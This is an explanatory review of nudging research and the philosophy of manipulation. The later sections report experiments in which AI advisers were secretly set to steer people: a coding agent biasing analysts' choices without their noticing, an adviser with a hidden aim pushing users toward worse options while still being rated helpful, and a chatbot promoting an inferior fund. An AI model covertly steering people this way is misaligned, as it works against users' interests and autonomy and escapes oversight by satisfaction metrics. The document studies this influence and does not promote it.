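Only the algorithm's messages made a detectable difference. The 296 steps are about 5% of what participants walked beforehand. In the second month, the algorithm led random messages by 147 steps and the fixed rule by 135. Both comparisons were among the four that the researchers had planned as their main test, and none of the four was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 210-step lead over no nudges would be significant without that correction, but it was not one of the four. The trial is therefore good evidence that the algorithm got people walking more for a month, but weak evidence that it continued to outperform random messages. In the journal version, Armento Lee and colleagues acknowledge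 that long-term retention remains a challenge.

The group without nudges shows why a comparison is necessary. Its members received no messages, yet they averaged 6,050 steps in the first month, about 430 more than the average of 5,618 for all participants before the trial. Spring was coming, and people who join a study after an inactive month tend to move back towards their usual level. If Google had looked only at the people who got the algorithm's messages, it would have seen a rise of more than 600 steps and might have credited the algorithm with all of it.

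A weakness of this large trial is that the researchers analysed only 7,711 people, or 57% of those who entered the lottery. They excluded the rest for being too active beforehand or having too little data. They kept 55% of the group without nudges and 59% of the algorithm's group. A lottery makes groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike when people are excluded at different rates. If the exclusions removed more inactive people from the group without nudges, the true effect is larger than the measured one, and if they removed more active people from that group, it is smaller.

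*NudgeRank* reports that, over 12 weeks, 84,764 people who received its daily nudges took 6.17% more steps than a similar number of users who received none and were matched to them by age, sex and previous activity. This comparison measures the combined effect of the nudges and the algorithm that chose them. No group received randomly chosen nudges, so the comparison can't show whether the algorithm's choices mattered.

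### Why a shift in choices is not a gain in welfare

Google's algorithm counted every extra step as a success. But a nudge can move choices in the intended direction and still leave people worse off. Suppose a nudge gets 100 people to switch to another option. The switch is right for 30 of them, who gain 4 points each, and wrong for the other 70, who lose 3 points each. Measured by how many people switch, the nudge succeeds with all 100, but the group loses 210 − 120 = 90 points.

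*When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives a realistic version of this. Some people drink too many sugary drinks because they don't think about their health. Others think about it a great deal and already drink the right amount for them. A health warning may have no effect on the first group, for the same reason that they drink too much, and may frighten the second group into giving up something they enjoy. The warning would then reduce average consumption without making anyone better off.

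In their model, a person buys a drink if

v + γ + τ > p,

where p is the price, v is what the drink is really worth to them, γ is how much they overvalue it, and τ is how much the label changes what they are willing to pay. An ideal label would cancel each person's own error, so that τ = −γ. Whatever remains, γ + τ, is a distortion. The expected loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion, because doubling it leads to about twice as many mistaken purchases and also doubles the average cost of each. Take two invented people and two labels, each of which lowers willingness to pay by 1 on average:

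| | Distortion, inattentive person | Distortion, health-conscious person | Average distortion | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Label that only the inattentive person heeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label that only the health-conscious person heeds | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Average effects alone would not distinguish the two labels, although one removes the whole loss and the other doubles it. The average squared distortion equals the square of the average distortion plus the variance, which measures how much people's distortions differ. Allcott and colleagues therefore examine both the average and the variance, though only the variance matters if a tax already corrects the average.

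Two online experiments tested labels, one on choices between cars that use more or less fuel and the other on choices between drinks with and without sugar. Every label reduced demand for the car that used more fuel or the sugary drink, so by the usual standard all of them succeeded. But the labels also made distortions in people's choices more variable. The fuel labels had no detectably larger effect on people who were making bigger mistakes, and the drink labels had the most effect on people who were making smaller ones. Without a tax, the best estimates are that the drink labels did slightly more good than harm and the fuel labels slightly more harm than good. With a well-chosen tax in place, both did harm. Graphic warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than plain nutrition facts did, but their overall effect was worse.

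These figures depend on knowing how wrong each person's choice was. For cars, the researchers could calculate this from people's mileage and fuel prices, but the leasing choices were hypothetical. For drinks, about a fifth of participants received what they had chosen, but the researchers had to estimate the errors from questions about nutrition and self-control. Allcott and colleagues don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere, but their results show that a shift in choices isn't necessarily a benefit.

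A real-time system could in principle do better than a label by nudging only the people who are making the mistake. But an algorithm rewarded for people's responses learns who responds rather than who is making the mistake. In the drinks experiment, the people who responded most were those who needed the label least.

Being nudged can also be unpleasant. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied reports that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The reports raised welfare overall, but by less than the usual estimates, which leave out the burdens on recipients.

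### How large are the published effects?

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At d = 0.43, the average person with a nudge would score higher than about two thirds of the people without one.

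That average includes only published results. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, and a small trial can produce a significant result only if the measured effect is large. The Fitbit trial was precise to within about 160 steps either way. A trial of the same design with 40 people in each group would have needed a difference of nearly 1,100 steps to reach significance, more than three times the effect Google found. If journals published only the significant results from such trials, every published result would exaggerate an effect of that size. Most of the earlier studies of personalised exercise nudges that Armento Lee and colleagues list were this small, with a median below 100 participants.

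Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data from Mertens and colleagues. Their method combines several statistical models of how some results go unpublished, and gives most weight to the models that best predict the data. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. It fell from 0.25 to zero for nudges that give information, from 0.22 to 0.01 for reminders and similar help, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

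For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fit an average effect of zero and a nonzero one about equally well. They therefore don't establish that nudges don't work, although the paper's title is easy to misread that way. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. They found strong evidence against an average effect for only one of the three kinds of nudge, information, and moderate evidence against one for reminders. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used a different correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and also arrived at an average near zero.

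Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges both corrections because they assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, like a bell curve. Because 91% of the published effects are positive and many are close to zero, a symmetrical curve has to include many negative effects, which the corrections treat as unpublished. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot. The published data are consistent with both explanations. Using a method without the symmetry assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

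This is a fair criticism of the zero, but the 0.37 doesn't replace it. That average leaves out the failures, so it is too optimistic for someone about to try a new nudge, who doesn't know whether the result will be positive. The results also measure different things. One extreme effect, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Many customers cleared their plates and so had identical scores, which made the standard deviation tiny. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

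A better way around missing results is to find a set of trials with none missing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares every trial that two large American nudge units had run for government agencies with a sample of trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people doing what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, which small samples made worse, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves.

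A single paper can distort the academic figure of 8.7 percentage points. The research-methods blog Data Colada points to a study in which telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones raised the organic share from 25% to 76%, but the researchers had not assigned shoppers to the comparison group at random. Without this paper, the academic figure falls to 6.4 points.

For an ordinary nudge at scale, 1.4 points is the best of these estimates because it doesn't depend on a model of unseen results. The effect is small but real, an 8% increase over what people did without the nudge. Newer summaries haven't settled the average. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The synthesis found an average effect of 0.27, or 0.29 with one correction for publication bias and about zero with another, though such corrections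 can overshoot. For a designer, the average may matter less than the variation around it. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others. A trial in the setting where the system will run is therefore more useful than another average.

### Outcomes that few trials measure

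The HeartSteps and Fitbit trials took their main measurements while participants were still receiving messages, so they can't show what people did afterwards. Researchers who have measured behavior after a nudge stops have found that some of the effect remains. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that the savings from home energy reports shrink by 10% to 20% a year once the reports stop.

A lasting effect may be a habit rather than a skill. Someone who has walked at lunch for two months may keep doing so from habit and stop when they change jobs. *Emotion Beyond Bias* proposes looking for both persistence and transfer, meaning that the behaviour also appears in situations where the person never practised it. Buçinca and colleagues took a small step in this direction by including test questions that people answered without help. Researchers could withdraw a workplace assistant's suggestions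 from a random half of its users after some months and give everyone unfamiliar cases. If the people who lost the suggestions did worse than workers who had never had them, the assistant would have weakened their skill even while it improved their results.

Effects outside the nudged choice are also easy to miss. At Alibaba, top-rated workers who used the assistant in one chat took longer in their other chats. A trial that measured only the nudged chat would not have recorded this delay.

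Asking people what they thought of the nudges is a limited way to measure their effect. In the final survey of the Fitbit trial, about 78% of respondents in the algorithm's group would recommend the nudges to friends or family, but 49% of respondents in the group that had received no nudges would too.

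## How far do people follow an AI system's push without noticing it?

People often misjudge what influenced their own choices. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with altered prices to students and to estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average. The altered prices swayed the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

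Three experiments published in 2026 tested how strongly an AI adviser can sway people without their noticing. In each, the researchers set the adviser to favour one option and didn't tell the person which.

### Experts working with a coding agent

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts with experience of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) spent about an hour on a task with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They played the lead analyst of a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advice service for farms that wanted it. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

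Before reaching a recommendation, the analysts faced four choices with no single correct answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity by crop yield per hectare, or by yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much their results changed over time
- assess the service for all members, or only for the farms that enrolled
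- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, called its lean. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its lean, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. This overstates the agent's influence, because people who ignored it would still agree with a coin flip half the time. A better measure compares how often people choose an option, A, when the agent leans towards it and when the agent leans towards the alternative, B. If people side with the agent 86% of the time in both cases, 86% choose A when it leans towards A, and 14% choose A when it leans towards B. The effect is therefore

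0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points.

The result is the same as if the coin had decided 72 of every 100 choices and the other 28 had split evenly, with 14 matching the agent's lean by chance. The 72-point difference is between choices made under opposite leans, so it doesn't measure how far the agent moved people from what they would have chosen alone.

When the agent opposed a side that an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% in those cases. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

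### How small choices settle a large one

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur about seven times in a hundred. This estimate is also less precise than the 72-point estimate, because each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered these comparisons publicly, which limits researchers' freedom to pick the analysis that gives the best result. This protection is weaker than usual because they registered after 17 people had started.

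In a further, unplanned analysis, the directions in which the AI system leaned on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Some of this accuracy could be luck, because the four coin flips that set those directions have 16 possible outcomes, with only about three analysts for each. But early choices could plausibly settle the recommendation. The cooperative's board had said that the service needed to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, so anything that moved the estimate across that threshold could reverse the advice.

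In an invented example, the service raises a farm's yield by 5% and its operating costs by 3%. If the analyst measures productivity per hectare, it rises by 5%, and the analyst recommends extending the service. Productivity relative to costs rises by only about 1.9% (1.05/1.03 − 1), and an analyst using that measure recommends ending the service. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one of these measures can therefore change the recommendation without mentioning it.

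The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The agent's lean raised the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.110), and fifty people are too few to rule out such an effect. The results fit an explanation in which the agent influenced the analysis and the analysts then mostly followed their estimates. If so, a manager who checked only whether the recommendation matched the estimate would usually miss the agent's influence.

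KIberblick reports that without an assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. In normal use, a shared default like this pushes all analysts the same way, whereas leans assigned by coin flip push different analysts in different directions. If ten analysts each followed such an agent 86% of the time, all ten would choose its option in 22% of cases, compared with about 0.1% if each was equally likely to choose either option. Someone reading the ten reports could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

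### An adviser with a hidden aim

Both options in the farming task were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no obvious mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested advice that favoured options that were worse for the people receiving it. They published a revised version in the journal PNAS in September 2026.

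The 233 participants each considered three situations. Some made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others decided how to handle emotional difficulties, such as a fight with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. People rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

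One adviser aimed to benefit the person. A second had a hidden aim: its instructions awarded it 100 points if the person ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior ones and nothing for the best. A third had the same aim and a set of influence tactics from psychology. The preprint gives these results:

| Adviser | Financial: switched to a worse option | Financial: switched to the best | Emotional: switched to a worse option | Emotional: switched to the best |
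|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Even with the neutral adviser, people switched to a worse financial option in more than a quarter of cases, so the hidden aim accounts for about 33 of the 61 points. For emotional choices, it accounts for about 30 points. The exact sizes are uncertain, but all the reported figures indicate a large effect. The preprint's abstract gives the first figure in the table as 35.8%, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the published version gives shifts of up to 38 points for financial choices and 20 for emotional ones.

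Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not reliably increase the harm. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, and the adviser without a list could still come up with its own tactics. The comparison therefore suggests that someone who wants to steer people needs no expertise in psychology, but it does not suggest that the tactics are harmless.

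Most people still called the advisers helpful. For financial choices, 97.5% said this of the neutral adviser, 86.8% of the adviser with a hidden aim, and 78.9% of the one that also had tactics. For emotional choices, the hidden aim made almost no difference (about 86%, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser), but the figure fell to 75.6% when the adviser also had tactics. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could easily miss that its adviser was working against its users.

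Some people did become suspicious. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 13.2% of those who discussed financial choices with the second adviser mentioned ulterior motives without being asked about them, as did 28.9% of those with the third. The third adviser's tactics made it easier to spot but no more effective. More people may have had doubts and not written them down.

All the choices were hypothetical, so they had no real effect on anyone's money or friendships. The advisers also had a profile of each person's personality, which makes this experiment closer to tailored nudging than the farming study was. No group talked to an adviser without the profile, so the profile's effect is unknown.

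### Two funds, one of them always worse

For *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an experiment at the University of Bayreuth that paid participants according to their choices. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 played investors, and the others played banks or human advisers. In each of six periods, an investor received 100 units of play money and decided how much to put into an index fund. The investor then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

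For someone who pays in x units each period, the final values are

A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth
B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth is the same for both providers, so which one is better depends only on x. At 45 units, A gives 39.13 × growth and B gives 37.83 × growth. At 100 units, A gives 89.18 × growth and B gives 91.18 × growth. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67, whatever the market does, so a choice can be called a mistake without knowing how much risk the investor is willing to take.

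Investors could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had the fees and the amount they were investing. It promoted a provider chosen at random. In an earlier check, the researchers simply asked the model for the better provider, and it was right 99% of the time. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider | Gap in points |
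|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. The chatbot raised this share by about 24 points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one.

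Like the 72 points in the farming study, the gap in the last column compares pushes in opposite directions. A gap of 52.8 points means investors took the chatbot's side about 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the analysts. The tasks differ too much to conclude that experts are easier to push. For example, the investors usually sent only one message, while the analysts worked with their agent for an hour.

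In the study described by Universität Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), AI was clearly more persuasive than human advisers only when ordinary participants played the advisers. When professionals promoted the worse provider, investors did about as badly as they did with the chatbot, and the difference of less than four points could be chance. The press release nevertheless describes AI as more persuasive than human financial advisers throughout the study.

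The stakes were also tiny. With average growth, an investor who put in all 100 units each period and then picked the wrong provider lost about 22 units, or 6 pence. Few people would work through the fees for 6 pence, so following the chatbot may have been a sensible way to save effort. People might check more when choosing a real pension, though real fees are harder to compare.

### When people know about the bias

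Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more wary of a chatbot from a bank with something to gain. They told investors using the bank's chatbot that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus depending on which provider they chose. The disclosure made no measurable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of these investors chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those who got the same advice from a neutrally presented chatbot.

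This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned which provider a chatbot promoted, but not which investors received the disclosure, because they ran the groups on different days. Adjusting for known differences between the groups, such as financial literacy, did not change the result. The estimate is also imprecise enough that the disclosure could have prevented up to about 10 points of the 29-point drop.

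The wording of the disclosure may explain more. Investors learned that the bank had an interest, but not which provider it favoured or that its bonus was £2.50. They couldn't correct for a bias without knowing its direction, and half the time the bank's interest matched their own. They could have ignored the chatbot with little loss of accuracy. Investors with the bank's chatbot chose correctly 62.6% of the time, averaged over cases where the bank's interest matched theirs and cases where it didn't, which is about the same as people without advice. A stronger test would use a notice such as "the bank earns more if you choose provider A".

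More explicit notices have also had disappointing results. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Greubel and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and telling people that the products were sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

Warnings seem to fail even when the AI makes no recommendation. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking while software suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. The writers' opinions moved towards that side without their realising it. Warning them beforehand did not prevent this, and telling them afterwards did not undo it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the research appeared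 in *Science Advances*.

Warning people about a bias may fail because it doesn't help them work out what they would have thought without it. An investor can check fees with a calculator, but someone who has just written a paragraph against fracking can't easily tell which parts of it reflect their own view.

### Good arguments or deference?

People can follow an adviser because its reasons convince them (persuasion) or because they assume it is probably right (deference). Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts in their study "were persuaded or went along". When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. That fits persuasion, but analysts who had deferred to the agent would probably use the same arguments if they had to justify their choices afterward.

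The farming task makes the two especially hard to separate because both options were defensible. An analyst who heard a good case for measuring yield per hectare, and no case for the alternative, could reasonably be convinced. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst might have been convinced by the case for the alternative. The fault would then lie more in what the agent left out than in the analyst's reasoning, as with Guo and Spiess's designer who misleads people by selecting true facts.

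The fund experiment can separate them a little further, because one provider was always worse and no sound overall argument could favour it. If people had responded only to good arguments, pushing the worse provider would have failed. If they had followed the chatbot regardless of its arguments, it should have worked equally well in both directions. To compare the two, take the people who would have chosen the other provider without advice:

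- promoting the better provider moved (87.2 − 63.7)/(100 − 63.7), or about 65% of them
- promoting the worse provider moved (63.7 − 34.4)/63.7, or about 46% of them

This assumes that nobody chose a provider because the chatbot opposed it. These figures suggest that being right helped the chatbot somewhat, but that it could still win over nearly half the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. The difference may instead arise because people who choose wrongly on their own are less sure and easier to persuade. The 46% also need not reflect deference, since a misleading argument can persuade people too. For example, provider A does charge less per payment for someone who invests 100 units, even though B is cheaper overall.

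Greubel and colleagues also searched the conversations for what made the chatbot more effective than people. Its choice of arguments and style of language explained little of the difference. GPT-5 mini's ratings of how persuasive each conversation was explained much more, and accounting for them reduced the gap between AI and human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so its ratings may be biased towards its own way of arguing. Ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. With further controls for language, a gap of 6.3 points remained, which could reflect people's trust in anything labelled AI.

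All three experiments left out two comparisons that would have made their results clearer. One would give some people the adviser's recommendation without reasons, others the reasons without a recommendation, and a third group both. The other would give everyone identical advice but tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

Deferring to an AI system isn't always a mistake, and people in the farming study had some reason to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips don't bear on this comparison, and the differences may have other explanations. But even if the agent is that good at code, that is no reason to trust a preference chosen by coin flip.

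What designers should do depends on which explanation is right. If people are persuaded by a one-sided case, the agent could give the best argument for each option. If they defer to the agent, it could ask for their view first, as in Yan's experiment with trainee teachers. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest both. Stating a view first may protect people less when the agent argues against it, since the analysts abandoned their initial side in 60% of the cases where the agent opposed it.

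### Failing to notice and failing to mention

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, but the other 85% may still have been aware of it. Analysts explaining a choice of method normally give their reasons for it, not the name of the colleague who suggested it. The agent also argued openly for its lean, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But they didn't know where the lean came from. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six people guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, and none suspected that a coin flip had determined the agent's lean.

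The analysts' ratings of the result are better evidence that they didn't notice the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident as the rest. Someone who has weighed an argument and accepted it can reasonably feel that the conclusion is their own. But they should be less confident if the conclusion depended on which argument happened to come up, and the analysts had no way to see that theirs did.

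Researchers could test awareness directly by asking people to estimate how often they would have chosen differently if the agent had taken the other side, then comparing the average estimate with the measured effect. This would work for the group but not for any one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have chosen if the agent had taken the other side.

### Does expertise protect people?

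In the farming study, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. With 50 participants, only a large difference would have shown up. The participants were experts in the method, not in farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Someone who had run a cooperative might have had firmer views on whether to give large farms more weight.

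The fund experiment suggests that financial knowledge doesn't help either, though the evidence may be weak. Investors who put in at least 67 units tended to know more about finance, and 87.7% of them chose the right provider without advice. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider, 48.4% did. Provider B was right for everyone in this group and wrong for everyone who invested less, yet about 72% of the smaller investors also chose B. Many people in both groups may have picked the lower percentage fee out of habit, so a correct choice was not good evidence that someone understood the decision.

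Experts scrutinised an AI agent's work more often than others did in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026). Twenty professionals used the agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts also broke the task into parts more often, though they completed less of it.

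The two studies are compatible, because the experts Ma and colleagues observed had mistakes to find. In the farming study, an expert could check every line of the agent's code, find it correct and still reach the recommendation that the coin toss had favoured. To discover the influence, they would have had to ask what the estimate would be under the other measure and whether that would change the recommendation.

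## When is a nudge manipulation?

Many of the analysts in the farming experiment would have chosen differently if a coin had landed the other way. Whether the coding agent manipulated them depends on what manipulation is. The word usually implies that influencing someone in that way wrongs them, even if the outcome is good. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count, and some use the word without implying a wrong.

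The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might instead make her feel guilty, nag her, play on her fears, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These tactics don't give her good reasons, but they don't force her either. Many nudges also fall somewhere between persuasion and coercion, which is why critics are suspicious of them.

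### Influence that bypasses reasoning

A nudge leaves every option open, so it doesn't reduce anyone's freedom in the narrow sense. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) suggests that people who feel uneasy about nudges are usually worried about autonomy rather than freedom. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch treat autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, and argue that nudges reduce this control unless they work by rational persuasion. *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich, 2015) quotes their warning that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing".

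Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys include bypassing reason in their definition of a nudge. Nudges, they write, work "by tapping into a-rational psychological mechanisms", rather than merely informing, persuading, paying or coercing people (quoted in Parmer 2023, *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*). They still defend nudging. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, may be using such a mechanism and may still be justified.

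However, very few influences bypass reasoning altogether. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink would do so, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's tactics would bypass Tonya's reasoning, because she can think about his nagging before she gives in. One reply is that manipulation only has to bypass conscious reasoning, which it could do by escaping the person's notice.

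### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They call an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites journalists who found that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager can see such an advertisement without knowing why it appeared at that moment.

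Klenk (2021) objects in *(Online) manipulation* that people can manipulate each other in plain sight. In one of his cases, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and knows why she is seeing the advertisements, but they make her doubt her decision.

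According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024), Susser and colleagues would class such open influence as coercion or as persuasion, perhaps using bad reasons. That could be true of the father, but the advertisers neither argue with Zaire nor force her. The philosopher Radim Belohrad suggests instead that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden for influence to be manipulative. This doesn't cover Zaire's case either, since she knows the advertisers want to sell her things.

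Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, people can prevent it by noticing it, which seems to make victims responsible for avoiding it. This objection is weaker. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, but a failed attempt can still be wrong, as with attempted fraud.

### Leading someone astray

Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do to a person's state of mind. As Werner explains it, beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person believes they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. A manipulator deliberately moves them away from these ideals.

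People often disagree about the ideal settings, such as whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. Noggle therefore uses the influencer's own standards, which makes manipulation similar to lying. Just as someone who repeats a falsehood they believe isn't lying, someone who frightens you about a danger they sincerely consider serious isn't manipulating you.

Werner objects that this view excuses some manipulators. In one of his examples, a racist school principal talks down to a student to make her afraid, because he believes that fear is the right state for her. In another, Egon believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By his own standards he never leads anyone astray, so on this view he could deceive everyone he meets without manipulating them.

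Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear isn't acting manipulatively, even if he is to blame for his false view. That is plausible if the racist does wrong in some other way, but it doesn't make Egon's case any easier to believe. Noggle could require influencers to consider the other person's perspective before their opinions count as opinions about what is ideal for that person. Werner argues that no plausible version of this requirement can stay neutral about whether the influencer's opinions are valid, and that neutrality was much of the account's appeal.

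### Careless influence

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chose their method. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if they

- aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's account, someone can manipulate people while caring about them. A person who sets a pension default may sincerely want people to have enough money in old age, but they still act manipulatively if they chose the default because it works and would have chosen it whether or not it showed anyone a reason to save.

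Klenk applies this test to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers want to increase use of the app no matter what, but not if the designers want to show people that there are reasons to meditate. The algorithm in Google's Fitbit trial would probably fail the test. Its reward was extra steps, so it would have favoured a message that gave no reason to walk if it got people to walk more.

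This makes manipulation very common, since few sellers choose their methods to reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this, but denies that manipulation is always wrong. Parents often influence small children this way, and he suspects it is often permissible. His reply answers the objection, but it means that a designer who learns that a nudge is manipulative still needs another theory to decide whether to remove it.

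In 2021 Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. The farming agent makes this harder to believe, because it helped experts with causal analysis and gave them arguments they later repeated. But a system that gives reasons can still fail Klenk's test. If it is rewarded only for changing people's choices, it might give reasons only when they are effective and otherwise use other means.

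### Nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". A fast, automatic process can meet this test. *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to such processes. A default, for example, can work as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often sensible.

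Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists decided whether a patient needed a scan. Of those who started from scratch, 54% ordered one. Others learned that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, and only 29% of them cancelled it. The researchers saw this as a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

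He concludes that refusing to nudge can itself threaten autonomy. A form with a bad default gives people a bad reason, and leaving it unchanged out of respect for their autonomy does not help them.

Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's argument but finds a gap in it. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that a reasoning process has misfired, but he then needs to explain what counts as misfiring and what the process is, not just that it is fast and effortless.

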